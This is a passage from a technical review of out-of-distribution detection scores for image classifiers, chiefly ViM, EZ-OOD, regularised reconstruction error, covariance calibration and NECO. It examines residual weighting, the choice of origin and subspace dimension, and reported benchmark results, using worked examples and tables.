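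The same weight raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. For ViM, AUROC rose from 72.0% to 77.4% on ResNet-50 and from 77.0% to 79.9% on ViT-B/16. The best weight depended on the network, as near-OOD gains levelled off at a weight of about 0.5 on some networks but kept growing on others. A weight of 0.25 kept most of the gain with a smaller loss in far-OOD detection.

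A score that multiplies its two parts together needs no weight, because multiplying one part by a constant multiplies every score by the same constant. But Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that adding a constant to one part can completely change how the score behaves.

Their own rule, SIRC, is for a classifier that should reject its own mistakes as well as OOD images. They argue that a weighted sum such as ViM's improves OOD detection at the expense of separating correct from incorrect predictions. When SIRC combines softmax confidence with the residual, it multiplies one minus the confidence by

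1 + exp((r − r̄) / s_r − 3)

This factor is 1.05 for an average residual, 2 for a residual three standard deviations above average, and 21 for one six above. The residual therefore has little effect until it is well above average. Because this version uses the logits only through the softmax, adding the same constant to every logit does not change the score.

### A weight chosen for each dataset: EZ-OOD

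Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Extremely Simple Out-of-distribution Detection for Audio-visual Generalized Zero-shot Learning*, use the same difference as ViM but set the weight by hand. Their system classifies video clips, some from classes it saw in training and some from new classes that it knows only through text descriptions. A detector called EZ-OOD first decides whether a clip belongs to a seen class, and the system then sends it to one of two classifiers. With the sign changed so that high values indicate OOD, the score is

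γr − LSE

The logits come from a three-layer network trained on the seen classes. The residual comes from the 1,536 audio and visual numbers that enter this network, whereas ViM uses the feature that enters the last layer. These numbers are not centred with ViM's shift to o.

The weight γ is 90 for VGGSound-GZSL, 205 for UCF-GZSL and 285 for ActivityNet-GZSL. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe γ as a hyperparameter that balances the two scales, and the main text gives no formula or validation procedure for choosing it. They measured AUROC on each dataset with seven values of γ from 0.1 to 1,000. AUROC was lower at both ends, where the score is almost entirely energy or almost entirely residual. Over a wide range in between, the sum had a higher AUROC than either part alone.

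The ablation compares the full score with each of its parts. The table gives AUROC in percent, and the values in the last column come from the model of two uncorrelated normal scores.

| Dataset | Energy | Residual | EZ-OOD | Best sum in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-GZSL | 81.97 | 68.73 | 84.33 | 85.0 |
| UCF-GZSL | 80.41 | 91.30 | 95.35 | 94.6 |
| ActivityNet-GZSL | 70.99 | 67.30 | 77.57 | 76.2 |

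The sum beats the better of its two parts by 2.4, 4.1 and 6.6 points. The gain is largest (6.6 points) on ActivityNet-GZSL, where the two parts are about equally good, and smallest (2.4 points) on VGGSound-GZSL, where the residual is much weaker than the energy. These gains are close to what the model predicts for two signals with independent errors.

If γ was chosen using the test data, the sum beating both parts is weak evidence that combining them helps. Very small and very large values of γ reproduce the two parts, so the best γ on a test set can hardly do worse than either. The size of the gain is more informative, though tuning would inflate it somewhat.

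Careful tuning may also have been unnecessary. Under the same model, equal standardised weights would give 83.9%, 94.1% and 76.1%, at most 1.1 points below the best sum. Setting these weights requires only ID data.

Better detection did not always improve the final classification much. Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured classification by the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes. On UCF-GZSL, this mean rose from 58.65% with the residual alone to 60.97% with the sum. On VGGSound-GZSL, it rose only from 17.84% with energy alone to 18.21% with the sum.

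## The origin of the feature space and the dimension of the subspace

The constant α scales a residual that depends on two choices, the origin o of the feature space and the dimension D of the principal subspace. The origin has little effect at the dimensions ViM uses, but it can have a large effect when D is small.

### What the origin does to the bias

Wang and colleagues choose o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b to remove the bias from the logits. Substituting it gives

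Wᵀ(x − o) = Wᵀx + Wᵀ(Wᵀ)⁺b

The matrix Wᵀ(Wᵀ)⁺ projects b onto the set of vectors that Wᵀ can produce. If Wᵀ has rank C, it can produce any list of C numbers, so the projection leaves b unchanged and the right-hand side is exactly l. Every logit is then zero at o, and the real logits have the same form as the virtual one. This is the reason for choosing o as the origin, and it concerns notation rather than detection. The paper's ablations vary D and α but not the origin.

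Wᵀ can have rank C only if the feature space has at least as many dimensions as there are classes. ViT-B/16 has N = 768 and C = 1000, so the vectors Wᵀx span at most 768 dimensions, and b generally has a component outside that span. In that case, the least-squares solution o minimizes the length of Wᵀo + b but doesn't make it zero.

The logits may not all be zero at the chosen origin o. Suppose a network has one feature and two classes, with weights 1 and −1 and biases 1 and 3, so the logits are x + 1 and −x + 3. The first is zero at x = −1 and the second at x = 3, so no point makes both zero. The formula for the origin gives o = 1, where both logits equal 2.

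This leftover bias is the same for every image and causes no error as long as the program computes the logits from the original feature and bias. pytorch-ood does this and uses o only for the residual. A program that computed the logits as Wᵀ(x − o) would be correct for ResNet-50 if W has rank 1,000, but generally wrong for ViT-B/16.

When N exceeds C, many points make every logit zero, because adding a null-space vector to o doesn't change any logit. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest of these points, which has no null-space component. In the 1,048 null-space directions of ResNet-50, ViM therefore measures features from zero, as it would without the shift.

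### The training mean and the uncentred matrix

The usual alternative to o is the mean of the training features, μ. Guan and colleagues use it, and so do Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier when they filter features by projection. Computing μ requires neither W nor b, so it also works for a network without a classification layer. Increasing every bias by the same amount generally moves o but doesn't change μ.

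A third option is to leave the features unshifted, as in the formula for NECO, a score by Ben Ammar and colleagues. The formula divides the length of a feature's projection onto the principal subspace by the length of the whole feature, both measured from zero.

The reference point also affects which subspace the method finds. Write m for μ − o and Σ for the covariance matrix of the K training features, which measures their variation about the mean. Expanding x − o as (x − μ) + m and averaging over the training images gives

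XᵀX / K = Σ + mmᵀ

The cross terms vanish because x − μ averages to zero. ViM takes its directions from the uncentred matrix on the left-hand side, while ordinary principal component analysis takes them from Σ alone. The extra term adds ‖m‖² to the mean square along the direction of m and nothing in perpendicular directions. If the mean is far from the origin, the leading ViM direction mostly points from o to the mean and reflects little of how the features differ from one another.

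Measuring features from zero instead of from their mean adds the squared mean to their mean square, and this extra term can be large. Many convolutional networks end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so every feature coordinate has a mean of zero or more. If each coordinate's mean equals its standard deviation, as in an exponential distribution, the extra term makes up half of the features' total mean square.

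This also changes the meaning of rules such as "keep 90%". In that example, the direction of the mean alone accounts for 50% of the uncentred total, so the other kept directions have to account for only 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points. The rule therefore keeps only about 80% of the variance.

### When the origin changes the residual

For a fixed principal subspace P, let Q be the projection onto the directions outside it. The residual measured from o is

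Q(x − o) = Q(x − μ) + Qm

If m lies in P, then Qm = 0 and the two residuals are equal for every image. Otherwise, they differ by the fixed vector Qm, so their lengths differ by at most ‖Qm‖.

For the subspace that ViM fits, there is a simple limit on ‖Qm‖. Let v be the unit vector along Qm. The training features have a mean coordinate of ‖Qm‖ along v, and a mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean. But v lies outside P, where no direction has a mean square above λ_{D+1} / K, the value for the first direction that ViM leaves out. So

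‖Qm‖² ≤ λ_{D+1} / K

This is the largest of the N − D terms that add up to the mean squared residual. ResNet-50 with D = 1000 has 1,048 such terms. If they were all equal, the feature mean could account for at most 0.1% of the mean squared residual. If the largest were 20 times the average, the limit would still be about 2%.

A method that centres its features also fits a different P, but ViM loses at most one direction by not centring. Together, m and the D − 1 leading directions of Σ span a D-dimensional subspace through o. This subspace leaves no more residual than the D − 1 directions leave around the mean, and ViM's own subspace fits at least as well. Losing one direction out of 512 or 1,000 should hardly matter, but losing one out of nine might.

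This makes some errors in the literature fairly harmless. For example, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes ViM's residual as a distance from the training mean. A program that computed it this way would give nearly the same residuals as ViM at the published dimensions.

At D = 1, the choice of origin can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose two classes have weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and no bias, so that o is (0, 0). The training features have horizontal coordinates of 2 or −2, equally often, and vertical coordinates that average 3 and typically differ from it by 0.1. The mean feature is therefore (0, 3).

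The features' mean squared distance from o is 4 horizontally and about 9 vertically, so ViM takes the vertical axis as P, and the residual is the horizontal distance from zero. If the origin is the mean instead, the features vary almost only horizontally around it, so P is horizontal and the residual is the vertical distance from height 3.

| Feature | LSE | Residual from o | Log-odds | Residual from the mean | Log-odds |
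|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3.00 | 3 | −0.002 | 0 | −3.0 |
| (0, 5) | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 2 | 39.3 |

The mean largest logit is 2. The mean residual is 2 when measured from o and 0.1 when measured from the mean, so α is 1 with o as the origin and 20 with the mean as the origin. The feature (3, 3) is at the normal height and clearly belongs to the first class, while (0, 5) is between the classes and far above every training feature. ViM ranks (3, 3) as less familiar than (0, 5) when the origin is o, and more familiar when the origin is the mean.

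### Rules for the dimension

Wang and colleagues set the subspace dimension D to 1,000 if the feature space has more than 1,500 dimensions and to 512 otherwise. They call the number of classes a natural choice for D, since an earlier method represents each class by a single direction. For networks that may have fewer feature dimensions than classes, they suggest from experience a value between N/3 and 2N/3, where N is the number of feature dimensions. For ViT-B/16, that range is 256 to 512, and they use 512.

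Guan and colleagues keep far fewer directions. They chose D by experiment, requiring it to keep about 90% of what they call the feature signal on the training set.

| Network | N | ID set | D | Share of N | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 2,048 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 49% | Wang and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | ImageNet | 512 | 67% | Wang and colleagues |
| Swin | 1,024 | ImageNet | 512 | 50% | Wang and colleagues |
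| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | ImageNet | 256 | 13% | Guan and colleagues |
| MobileNet-v2 | 1,280 | ImageNet | 128 | 10% | Guan and colleagues |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | CIFAR-10 | 9 | 2% | Guan and colleagues |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | CIFAR-100 | 49 | 10% | Guan and colleagues |
| WideResNet | 640 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 3% | Guan and colleagues |
| WideResNet | 640 | CIFAR-100 | 64 | 10% | Guan and colleagues |

A natural explanation of why the value is 9 for CIFAR-10 is that ten class means, measured from their overall mean, span at most nine directions, and these hold nearly all the variance in a strongly collapsed network. The means can span ten directions if they are measured from another origin. For ResNet-50, the two rules differ by 744 directions, which ViM includes in the principal subspace and the other method includes in the residual.

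ViM's suggestions for D conflict for Swin, whose features have 1,024 dimensions, slightly more than the number of classes. Setting D to the number of classes would leave 24 residual directions, whereas the rule based on N leaves 512. In their comparison with ViM, Ben Ammar and colleagues used 1,000 for SwinV2, a later Swin network with the same feature dimension, and cited ViM's recommendation for it. They describe the 1,000 as the dimension of the null space, so it is unclear whether they kept or discarded 1,000 directions. Neither reading matches the 512 that Wang and colleagues used for Swin. For ResNet-18, which the ViM paper does not cover, Ben Ammar and colleagues used 300 because it gave the lowest false positive rate.

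For its own method, the NECO paper chose a separate dimension for each combination of network and OOD set, taking the one with the lowest FPR95 on that same set. The best values run from 140 on ImageNet-O to 490 on iNaturalist for ViT-B/16, from 70 to 670 for SwinV2, and from 370 to 730 out of 768 for DeiT. The main results use these values and are therefore somewhat optimistic for a user who does not know what OOD images to expect. For actual use, the paper recommends the smallest number of directions that explains at least 90% of the training variance.

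pytorch-ood has no default and requires the user to supply D. If D is larger than N, the program replaces it with half of N and prints a warning, so a D of 1,000 becomes 384 for ViT-B/16. The check misses the case where D equals N, as with ViM's setting of 512 on a ResNet-18. The user then gets no warning, and the program divides by zero when it computes α.

### Too few directions

At D = 0 there is no principal subspace, so the residual norm is the length of the whole shifted feature, ‖x − o‖. A long feature then counts as evidence that an image is unfamiliar, which is often wrong because familiar images tend to have longer features.

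Suppose an ID feature has a length of 20 inside the principal subspace and 2 outside it, and an OOD feature has lengths of 18 and 5. At D = 0, the residual is the whole feature, so the residual lengths are 20.1 and 18.7, and the ID image is wrongly ranked as more likely to be OOD. Removing the principal subspace leaves residual lengths of 2 and 5, which rank the two images correctly.

If D is too small but not zero, the same problem occurs to a lesser degree, because strong directions left outside P dominate the residual. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* argues that neural collapse makes this worse. As the variation within classes shrinks to zero, the ratio of principal to residual energy grows without limit, so even one class-separating direction left in the residual can dominate it. Zöngür and colleagues split the feature space using the classifier's weights and found that detection similarly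 got worse when directions used for classification ended up in the part meant to exclude them.

### Too many directions

When D is close to N, the residual contains only the few directions in which training features vary least, so its raw length is tiny. The factor α corrects for this by dividing by the mean residual length, which keeps the average virtual logit the same whether the residual has one direction or a thousand.

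The virtual logit's random variation does change, however. Suppose the ID coordinates in the k = N − D residual directions are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. The residual norm then has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2k) times its mean, unless k is very small. The table gives this relative spread, the standard deviation of the virtual logit if the mean maximum logit is 10, and the size of a 10% increase in the residual norm in ID standard deviations.

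| Residual directions | Relative spread | Standard deviation of αr | Size of a 10% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| 24 | 15% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 256 | 4.4% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 1,048 | 2.2% | 0.22 | 4.6 |

With one residual direction, the virtual logit varies by 7.6 among ordinary images, enough to obscure most differences in the log-sum-exp. With 256 or more directions, the random variations largely average out, and even a 10% increase is noticeable. Real residuals vary more than this because their coordinates have unequal variances and are not independent, but very small residual spaces should still be unreliable because they have too few coordinates for the variations to average out.

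The directions with the smallest eigenvalues can still contain useful evidence, as *MaRS* showed with microscope images, but a very large D leaves too few of them to average over.

A large D also makes the residual miss more kinds of OOD image. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that colour differences in unfamiliar artefacts move features along directions in which training features already vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight, which could explain why methods based on it miss some artefacts. The residual gives no weight to directions inside P, and each increase in D adds another direction to P. ViM can then detect changes along these directions only through the logits.

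### How much the dimension matters in practice

Wang and colleagues varied D on BiT and ViT-B/16 and found that performance changed little over a wide range. Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their results got slowly worse as D shrank, but the method still worked well when the subspace kept only 70% of the signal.

Both studies varied D in a score that also contains an energy term, so the flat curves are weaker evidence than they seem that the residual itself is insensitive to D. On ViT-B/16, if a bad choice of D made the residual useless but harmless, ViM's average AUROC would drop by only 1.3 points, to that of the energy score. In Guan and colleagues' method, the energy term also includes ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values and is a strong detector without any residual. Testing the residual alone at different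 values of D would be stricter.

NECO's results vary more at low dimensions. Ben Ammar and colleagues found that its AUROC and FPR95 stayed fairly stable once D passed a threshold, which differed between networks and datasets. Where the curve is flat, the best value of D can be almost anywhere, which helps explain why the best values range so widely. Using 300 where the best value is 490 may therefore make very little difference to performance.

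### The residual space in a Mahalanobis distance

Dynamic Covariance Calibration, by Guo and colleagues, uses a residual space but no logits, virtual or otherwise. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a feature to the nearest class mean, but adjusts the covariance matrix for each new image.

1. Scale every feature to length one. Compute the class means and the within-class covariance Σ_W, which measures how features vary around the mean of their own class.
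2. Take the eigenvectors of Σ_W with the smallest eigenvalues as the residual space.
3. Project the new feature f onto this space to get f_r, and subtract f_r f_rᵀ from Σ_W.
4. Use the inverse of the result to measure the distance from f to each class mean, and take the smallest. A large distance suggests an OOD image.

Outliers in the training data may have inflated the covariance in the direction of an OOD image, which makes the distance too small. Step 3 is meant to increase the distance by reducing the covariance in that direction. Guo and colleagues confine the change to the residual space so that it does not disturb the main structure of the ID features.

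This holds only if p = f_rᵀΣ_W⁻¹f_r is below 1. In the paper's ImageNet measurements, p is far above 1, and the effect reverses. For example, if the residual space has one direction, with variance 1 and class mean zero, a residual of 3 adds 9 to the ordinary squared distance. After the adjustment, the "variance" is 1 − 9 = −8, and the same residual adds 9/(−8), or about −1.1. A residual of 6 adds 36 before the adjustment and about −1.0 after it.

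The adjustment removes nearly all the influence of the residual's length. If there are several residual directions and the class mean's residual is not zero, what remains is mostly the part of the class mean's residual that is perpendicular to f_r. The adjusted score therefore depends on whether the image's residual points in the same direction as the class mean's, which is quite different from what ViM measures.

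Guo and colleagues also tried the adjustment on an ordinary Euclidean distance. Because the features have length one, p cannot exceed 1 there, so the adjustment works as they intended. It raised AUROC by at most 0.9 points on five networks and made no difference on ResNet-50.

The full method nevertheless performs well. Across four ImageNet networks and six OOD sets, its average AUROC is 88.7%, compared with 87.2% for ViM and 81.3% for Energy. Most of its lead over ViM comes from ResNet-50, where it is 3.5 points ahead. The two are nearly equal on a vision transformer. The method does less well on near-OOD images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, it averages 79.8%, compared with 81.5% for ViM and 68.8% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

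The ablation shows that the choice of matrix can matter a great deal. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Version | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, no adjustment | 92.51 | 82.49 |
| Adjustment in the whole space, within-class covariance | 94.24 | 81.88 |
| Adjustment in the residual space, within-class covariance | 94.27 | 87.43 |
| Adjustment in the residual space, full covariance | 82.72 | 87.31 |

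Confining the adjustment to the residual space improves performance by 5.6 points on ResNet-50 but not at all on the ViT. Replacing the within-class covariance with the full one lowers performance by 11.6 points on the ViT but barely lowers it on ResNet-50. The full covariance also includes the differences between class means, so a direction that separates classes will usually count as principal, whereas under the within-class covariance it can belong to the residual space. The replacement changes both the residual space and the distance, so the ablation does not show which change caused the loss.

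The dimension had a much smaller effect. For two DenseNets, convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AUROC varied little with the number of residual directions (N − D in ViM) and peaked at about 250. On ImageNet, the curves for the ViT and ResNet-50 were also stable at first. But the length of the residual hardly affects this score, so these curves are weak evidence about the best D for ViM.

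### Choosing without OOD images

None of the three origins requires OOD images, and neither does a rule for D based on N, C or a share of the variance. ID data can rule out some bad values of D. The rank of XᵀX is at most K, the number of training images used for the fit. With 500 images and D = 1,000, every training residual is zero and α is undefined. If K is only slightly larger than D, the training residuals are not zero but are much smaller than those of new ID images, which makes α too large. Comparing the mean residual on the training images with that on held-out ID images reveals this problem, which should not arise with the 200,000 images that Wang and colleagues used.

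Held-out ID images can also show how much the residual varies relative to its mean, and so whether random variation will dominate the virtual logit, but not whether OOD features will leave the subspace or in which directions.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tune the dimension on ID validation images, choosing the value with the lowest AUGRC. The only errors in such a set are misclassified images, so this procedure selects the dimension that works best for detecting misclassifications. That dimension may not suit OOD detection, since misclassified images can have small residuals.

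Wang and colleagues suggest tuning D on a held-out OOD set if the application allows it. The chosen dimension then depends on which OOD images the user has. For NECO on ViT-B/16, tuning would give 140 directions on ImageNet-O and 270 on SUN.

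## Dividing by the feature norm

A residual norm depends on a feature's length as well as its direction. Doubling x − o doubles the residual norm without changing the feature's direction. Guan and colleagues argue that this dependence hides much of the evidence in the residual, so they divide the residual norm by the feature's length. NECO, by Ben Ammar and colleagues, also divides by the feature's length, but its numerator is the length of the part of the feature inside the principal subspace.

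### Length and angle

Guan and colleagues measure features from the training mean μ. Let θ be the angle between x − μ and its projection onto P. The projection and the residual are the two short sides of a right triangle, and x − μ is the long side, so

reconstruction error = ‖x − μ‖ sin θ

Suppose an ID feature lies 20 units from the mean at an angle of 30° to the subspace, and an OOD feature lies 15 units away at 42°. The errors are 20 sin 30° = 10 and 15 sin 42° ≈ 10.04. The OOD feature has a larger angle, as one would hope, but it is also shorter, so the two errors are nearly equal.

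Guan and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures tended to have larger angles and smaller lengths than ImageNet images, and their errors overlapped heavily with ImageNet's.

Guan and colleagues put the mean squared distance from μ at 393 or more for ImageNet images. For OOD images, it was at most 388 on Textures, 370 on iNaturalist, 335 on SUN and 334 on Places. These figures are bounds because the calculation adds an allowance for skewed feature values, which can raise an OOD variance by up to 45%. The allowance is unnecessary, since a plain average of squared distances is an unbiased estimate whatever the shape of the distribution. Without it, the OOD figures would be lower and the gap wider. Guan and colleagues leave open why OOD features vary less.

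### The regularised error

Their remedy is the regularised reconstruction error:

r_reg = reconstruction error / ‖x‖

If the ID feature in the example has a norm of 20 and the OOD feature has a norm of 15, their r_reg values are 0.50 and 0.67, so the two no longer tie.

The numerator is measured from μ and the denominator from zero, so r_reg is not exactly sin θ and can exceed 1. For example, a feature of length 1 with an error of 2 has an r_reg of 2.

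Guan and colleagues describe the separation as still weak after the division, and use r_reg only in combination with other scores. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of feature length without any logits, using a released ResNet-50 and the same four OOD sets. The ordinary reconstruction error had an average AUROC of 57.46%, not much better than guessing. Scaling every feature to length one before fitting and scoring raised this to 83.86% and cut FPR95 from 84.41% to 58.40%. The scaling also changes which subspace the method fits, so this does not test r_reg itself, but it is strong evidence that differences in feature length had made the reconstruction error less useful on this network.

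Fang and colleagues instead attribute the effect to the centring step, which subtracts the mean of the ID features from OOD features whose own mean is far away. Scaling brings the two means closer together. Both explanations start from the same difference in feature length, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

The benefit varies by network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared the Mahalanobis score with a version that first scales features to length one. The scaled version did better in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 but in only 61% on fine-tuned vision transformers.

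### Multiplying by the log-sum-exp

Guan and colleagues combine the regularised error with the logits by multiplication:

D = (1 − r_reg) × LSE

A high value suggests an ID image. Expanding the product gives

D = LSE − r_reg × LSE

With its sign flipped so that high values also suggest ID, ViM is LSE − αr, so two images with the same residual norm have their scores reduced by the same amount. In the product, the reduction also depends on the image's log-sum-exp. If two images both have an r_reg of 0.4, the reduction is 8 for one with a log-sum-exp of 20 and 2 for one with a log-sum-exp of 5.

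The product therefore lowers the score most for images that rank as most familiar by the energy score. This is useful if an OOD image has mistakenly high logits, since its energy score then needs the largest correction. However, a familiar image with high logits also has more subtracted from its score for the same relative error.

The final score still depends on feature length after the division. In a network without biases, doubling a feature doubles every logit and roughly doubles the log-sum-exp if one logit is far above the rest. If features are measured from zero, r_reg stays the same, so D also roughly doubles. A long feature no longer looks unfamiliar just because its residual is long, but its length still makes it look more familiar through the logits.

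The formula goes wrong when the log-sum-exp is negative. With a log-sum-exp of −2, an r_reg of 0.1 gives D = −1.8 and an r_reg of 0.6 gives D = −0.8, so the image with the larger error looks more familiar. How likely this is depends on the average logit, because

LSE ≥ mean logit + ln C

A negative log-sum-exp therefore requires an average logit below −6.9 with 1,000 classes, or below −2.3 with 10. This cannot happen in a classifier whose logits average zero, but a constant shift in the logits could cause it. Subtracting each image's mean logit before computing the log-sum-exp prevents this.

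A similar reversal occurs if r_reg exceeds 1 while the log-sum-exp is positive. The factor 1 − r_reg is then negative, and higher logits make the image look less familiar.

### How much of the result comes from ReAct

Guan and colleagues multiplied four existing scores by 1 − r_reg. Two of them, BATS and ReAct, change unusual feature values before computing the energy. The table gives averages over the four OOD sets for ResNet-50, in percent.

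| Base score | FPR95 alone | FPR95 with the error | AUROC alone | AUROC with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.95 | 62.71 | 81.99 | 84.60 |
| Energy | 58.41 | 49.50 | 86.17 | 88.81 |
| BATS | 44.01 | 33.23 | 90.69 | 92.56 |
| ReAct | 31.43 | 18.66 | 92.95 | 95.78 |

The main result is the FPR95 of 18.66% in the last row, which is 39.75 points below that of the energy score. ReAct accounts for 68% to 78% of this improvement, depending on whether it is added before or after the error. Adding ReAct first lowers the FPR95 by 26.98 points, and the error then lowers it by another 12.77. In the other order, the error lowers it by 8.91 points and ReAct by another 30.84. The error is still useful, and it helps more with ReAct than without it.

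Much of the improvement from including the error comes from Textures. With Energy as the base score, fusing it with the error lowered FPR95 by 24.4 points on Textures, 5.4 on iNaturalist, 5.1 on SUN and 0.8 on Places. The fused score still beat Energy on all four datasets, while ViM did worse than Energy on three of them with the same network.

The results for MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional network, are similar. FPR95 fell from 62.39% to 55.11% for Energy and from 48.91% to 36.75% for ReAct, but for BATS it rose by about one point on iNaturalist and two on Places.

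The error sometimes hurts performance on small images. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, it slightly raised average FPR95 with three of the four base scores (from 24.71% to 25.19% with Energy), although AUROC improved in each case. The paper's best CIFAR-10 result, an FPR95 of 13.06%, uses a network trained with LogitNorm, a modified training loss, so it is not purely post-hoc. That network already had an FPR95 of 15.03% without the error.

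Guan and colleagues found that adding the error to ReAct lowered average FPR95 from 51.11% to 43.64% for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. FPR95 fell from 43.10% to 24.80% on SVHN and from 53.31% to 35.80% on Textures, but it rose from 54.40% to 60.34% on Tiny ImageNet and from 70.80% to 79.83% on Places365. ViM also did worse than Energy on Tiny ImageNet and Places365 in the CIFAR-100 tests in *CORE*. Dividing by the length does not help if an OOD image's feature points into the subspace.

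Fang and colleagues replaced the linear error in the ReAct version with each of two approximate Gaussian-kernel errors, computed on features scaled to length one. This lowered FPR95 from 18.66% to 17.68% with the first and 15.26% with the second.

### Neural collapse

Ben Ammar and colleagues reach a similar ratio by a different argument, based on neural collapse, a pattern that can appear when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training images. Each class's features shrink toward their mean, and the class's weights align with that mean. Measured from their overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two. The network also comes to predict the class with the nearest mean.

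With ten classes, the angle between two class means is about 96°. With 1,000 classes, it is almost exactly a right angle.

Ben Ammar and colleagues saw that the mean OOD feature tended to become perpendicular to the ID class means during training on CIFAR-10, and they propose a fifth property based on this. They measure it with the average absolute cosine between the OOD mean and the class means, which is zero if the property holds exactly.

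The evidence on ImageNet is less clear. During fine-tuning of a pretrained ViT-B/16, the cosine started at about 0.2 for the worst OOD set and fell only slightly, so most of the near-perpendicularity was already there after pretraining. In 768 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so 0.2 still indicates some alignment.

### The NECO score

If OOD features are perpendicular to the class means, little of their length should lie in the principal subspace. NECO measures the share that does. With the D principal directions as the columns of U,

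NECO(x) = ‖Uᵀx‖ / ‖x‖

A value near 1 suggests an ID image. The formula is the same as NuSA's, except that NuSA uses the span of the class weights instead of the principal subspace.

The paper's theorem states that, under neural collapse and the fifth property, the mean OOD feature has a NECO value of zero for some subspace dimension, while every nonzero ID feature has a value above zero. The proof uses the lemma that two perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular when projected onto a subspace, which is false in general. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but projecting either onto the first axis gives (1, 0).

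The result for the OOD mean follows without the lemma. If the class means span the principal subspace, a vector perpendicular to all of them has no component in that subspace.

A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns only the mean OOD feature. Suppose the principal subspace is the first axis and two OOD features are (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their mean is (0, 1), which has a NECO value of zero, but each feature has a value of 0.95, so NECO would accept both. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add the hypothesis that OOD images form a single cluster perpendicular to the ID classes. In plots of the first two principal components for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the OOD points gather around zero, which supports the hypothesis.

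ResNet-18's features are never negative, so the inner product of any feature with a class mean is at least zero. The average over OOD images can then be zero only if every inner product is zero, which would close the gap. But the measured cosines only approach zero, and vision transformers, on which NECO does best, can have negative features.

### Sine and cosine

NECO and the relative residual contain the same information if they use the same origin and the same subspace. With R holding the remaining directions, as before, Pythagoras' theorem gives

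‖Uᵀx‖² + ‖Rᵀx‖² = ‖x‖²

Dividing by ‖x‖² gives

NECO² + (‖Rᵀx‖ / ‖x‖)² = 1

One ratio is cos θ and the other is sin θ. As θ grows from 0° to 90°, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so on their own the two ratios rank images identically. NECO's reasoning about where ID features lie therefore leads to the same detector as the older reasoning about what falls outside the subspace.

The two ratios stop being equivalent when a method multiplies them by a logit. Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply NECO by the maximum logit, mainly to calibrate it for vision transformers, and they note that this also adds class information. The table compares the factors in the two products at the angles from the earlier example.

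| Angle | 1 − sin θ | cos θ |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 42° | 0.33 | 0.74 |

Increasing the angle from 30° to 42° cuts the first factor by 34% and the second by 14%. In this range, departure from the subspace therefore affects Guan and colleagues' product much more than it affects NECO's.

Multiplying by the maximum logit also makes the score depend on the feature's length again. Without biases, the maximum logit is proportional to ‖x‖ for a fixed direction, which cancels the division by ‖x‖. The NECO product is then the length of the projection times a number that depends only on the feature's direction.

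### NECO and its parts

The paper reports the ratio with and without the maximum logit for four ImageNet networks. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, over ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist, SUN and Places365. It also includes the paper's results for the undivided residual norm, measured from ViM's origin.

| Network | Residual norm | NECO ratio alone | Maximum logit | NECO with maximum logit |
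|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 90.85 | 91.51 | 92.99 | 94.05 |
| SwinV2 | 73.47 | 78.31 | 76.75 | 80.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.48 | 71.85 | 69.54 | 78.89 |
| DeiT | 77.18 | 60.10 | 75.86 | 77.44 |

The product has a higher average than either of its parts on every network, and its average FPR95 is lower. On ViT-B/16, FPR95 fell from 33.13% with the maximum logit to 27.51% with the product, and on SwinV2 it fell from 62.38% with the ratio to 59.19%. However, the ratio alone had a lower FPR95 than the product on SUN and Places365 with SwinV2.

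NECO beats ViM by about 0.5 points of AUROC on ViT-B/16, a gap small enough that it could come from tuning NECO's subspace dimension on each OOD set.

The ResNet-50 is also unusual. The energy score had an average AUROC of 49.48% on it, no better than guessing, compared with 86.17% on the ResNet-50 that Guan and colleagues used. The 7-point gain over the better of the two parts may therefore be weak evidence about other ResNet-50s.

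For ResNet-18, the paper reports NECO and the maximum logit but not the ratio on its own. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the maximum logit averaged 89.55% AUROC and NECO averaged 91.27%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the maximum logit averaged 76.34% and NECO 79.42%. That whole gain came from SVHN, where NECO scored 88.57% and the maximum logit 77.24%. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set, NECO was 5.2 points worse. As with ViM and the regularised error, the subspace term improved detection of the more distant images but worsened it for the closer ones.

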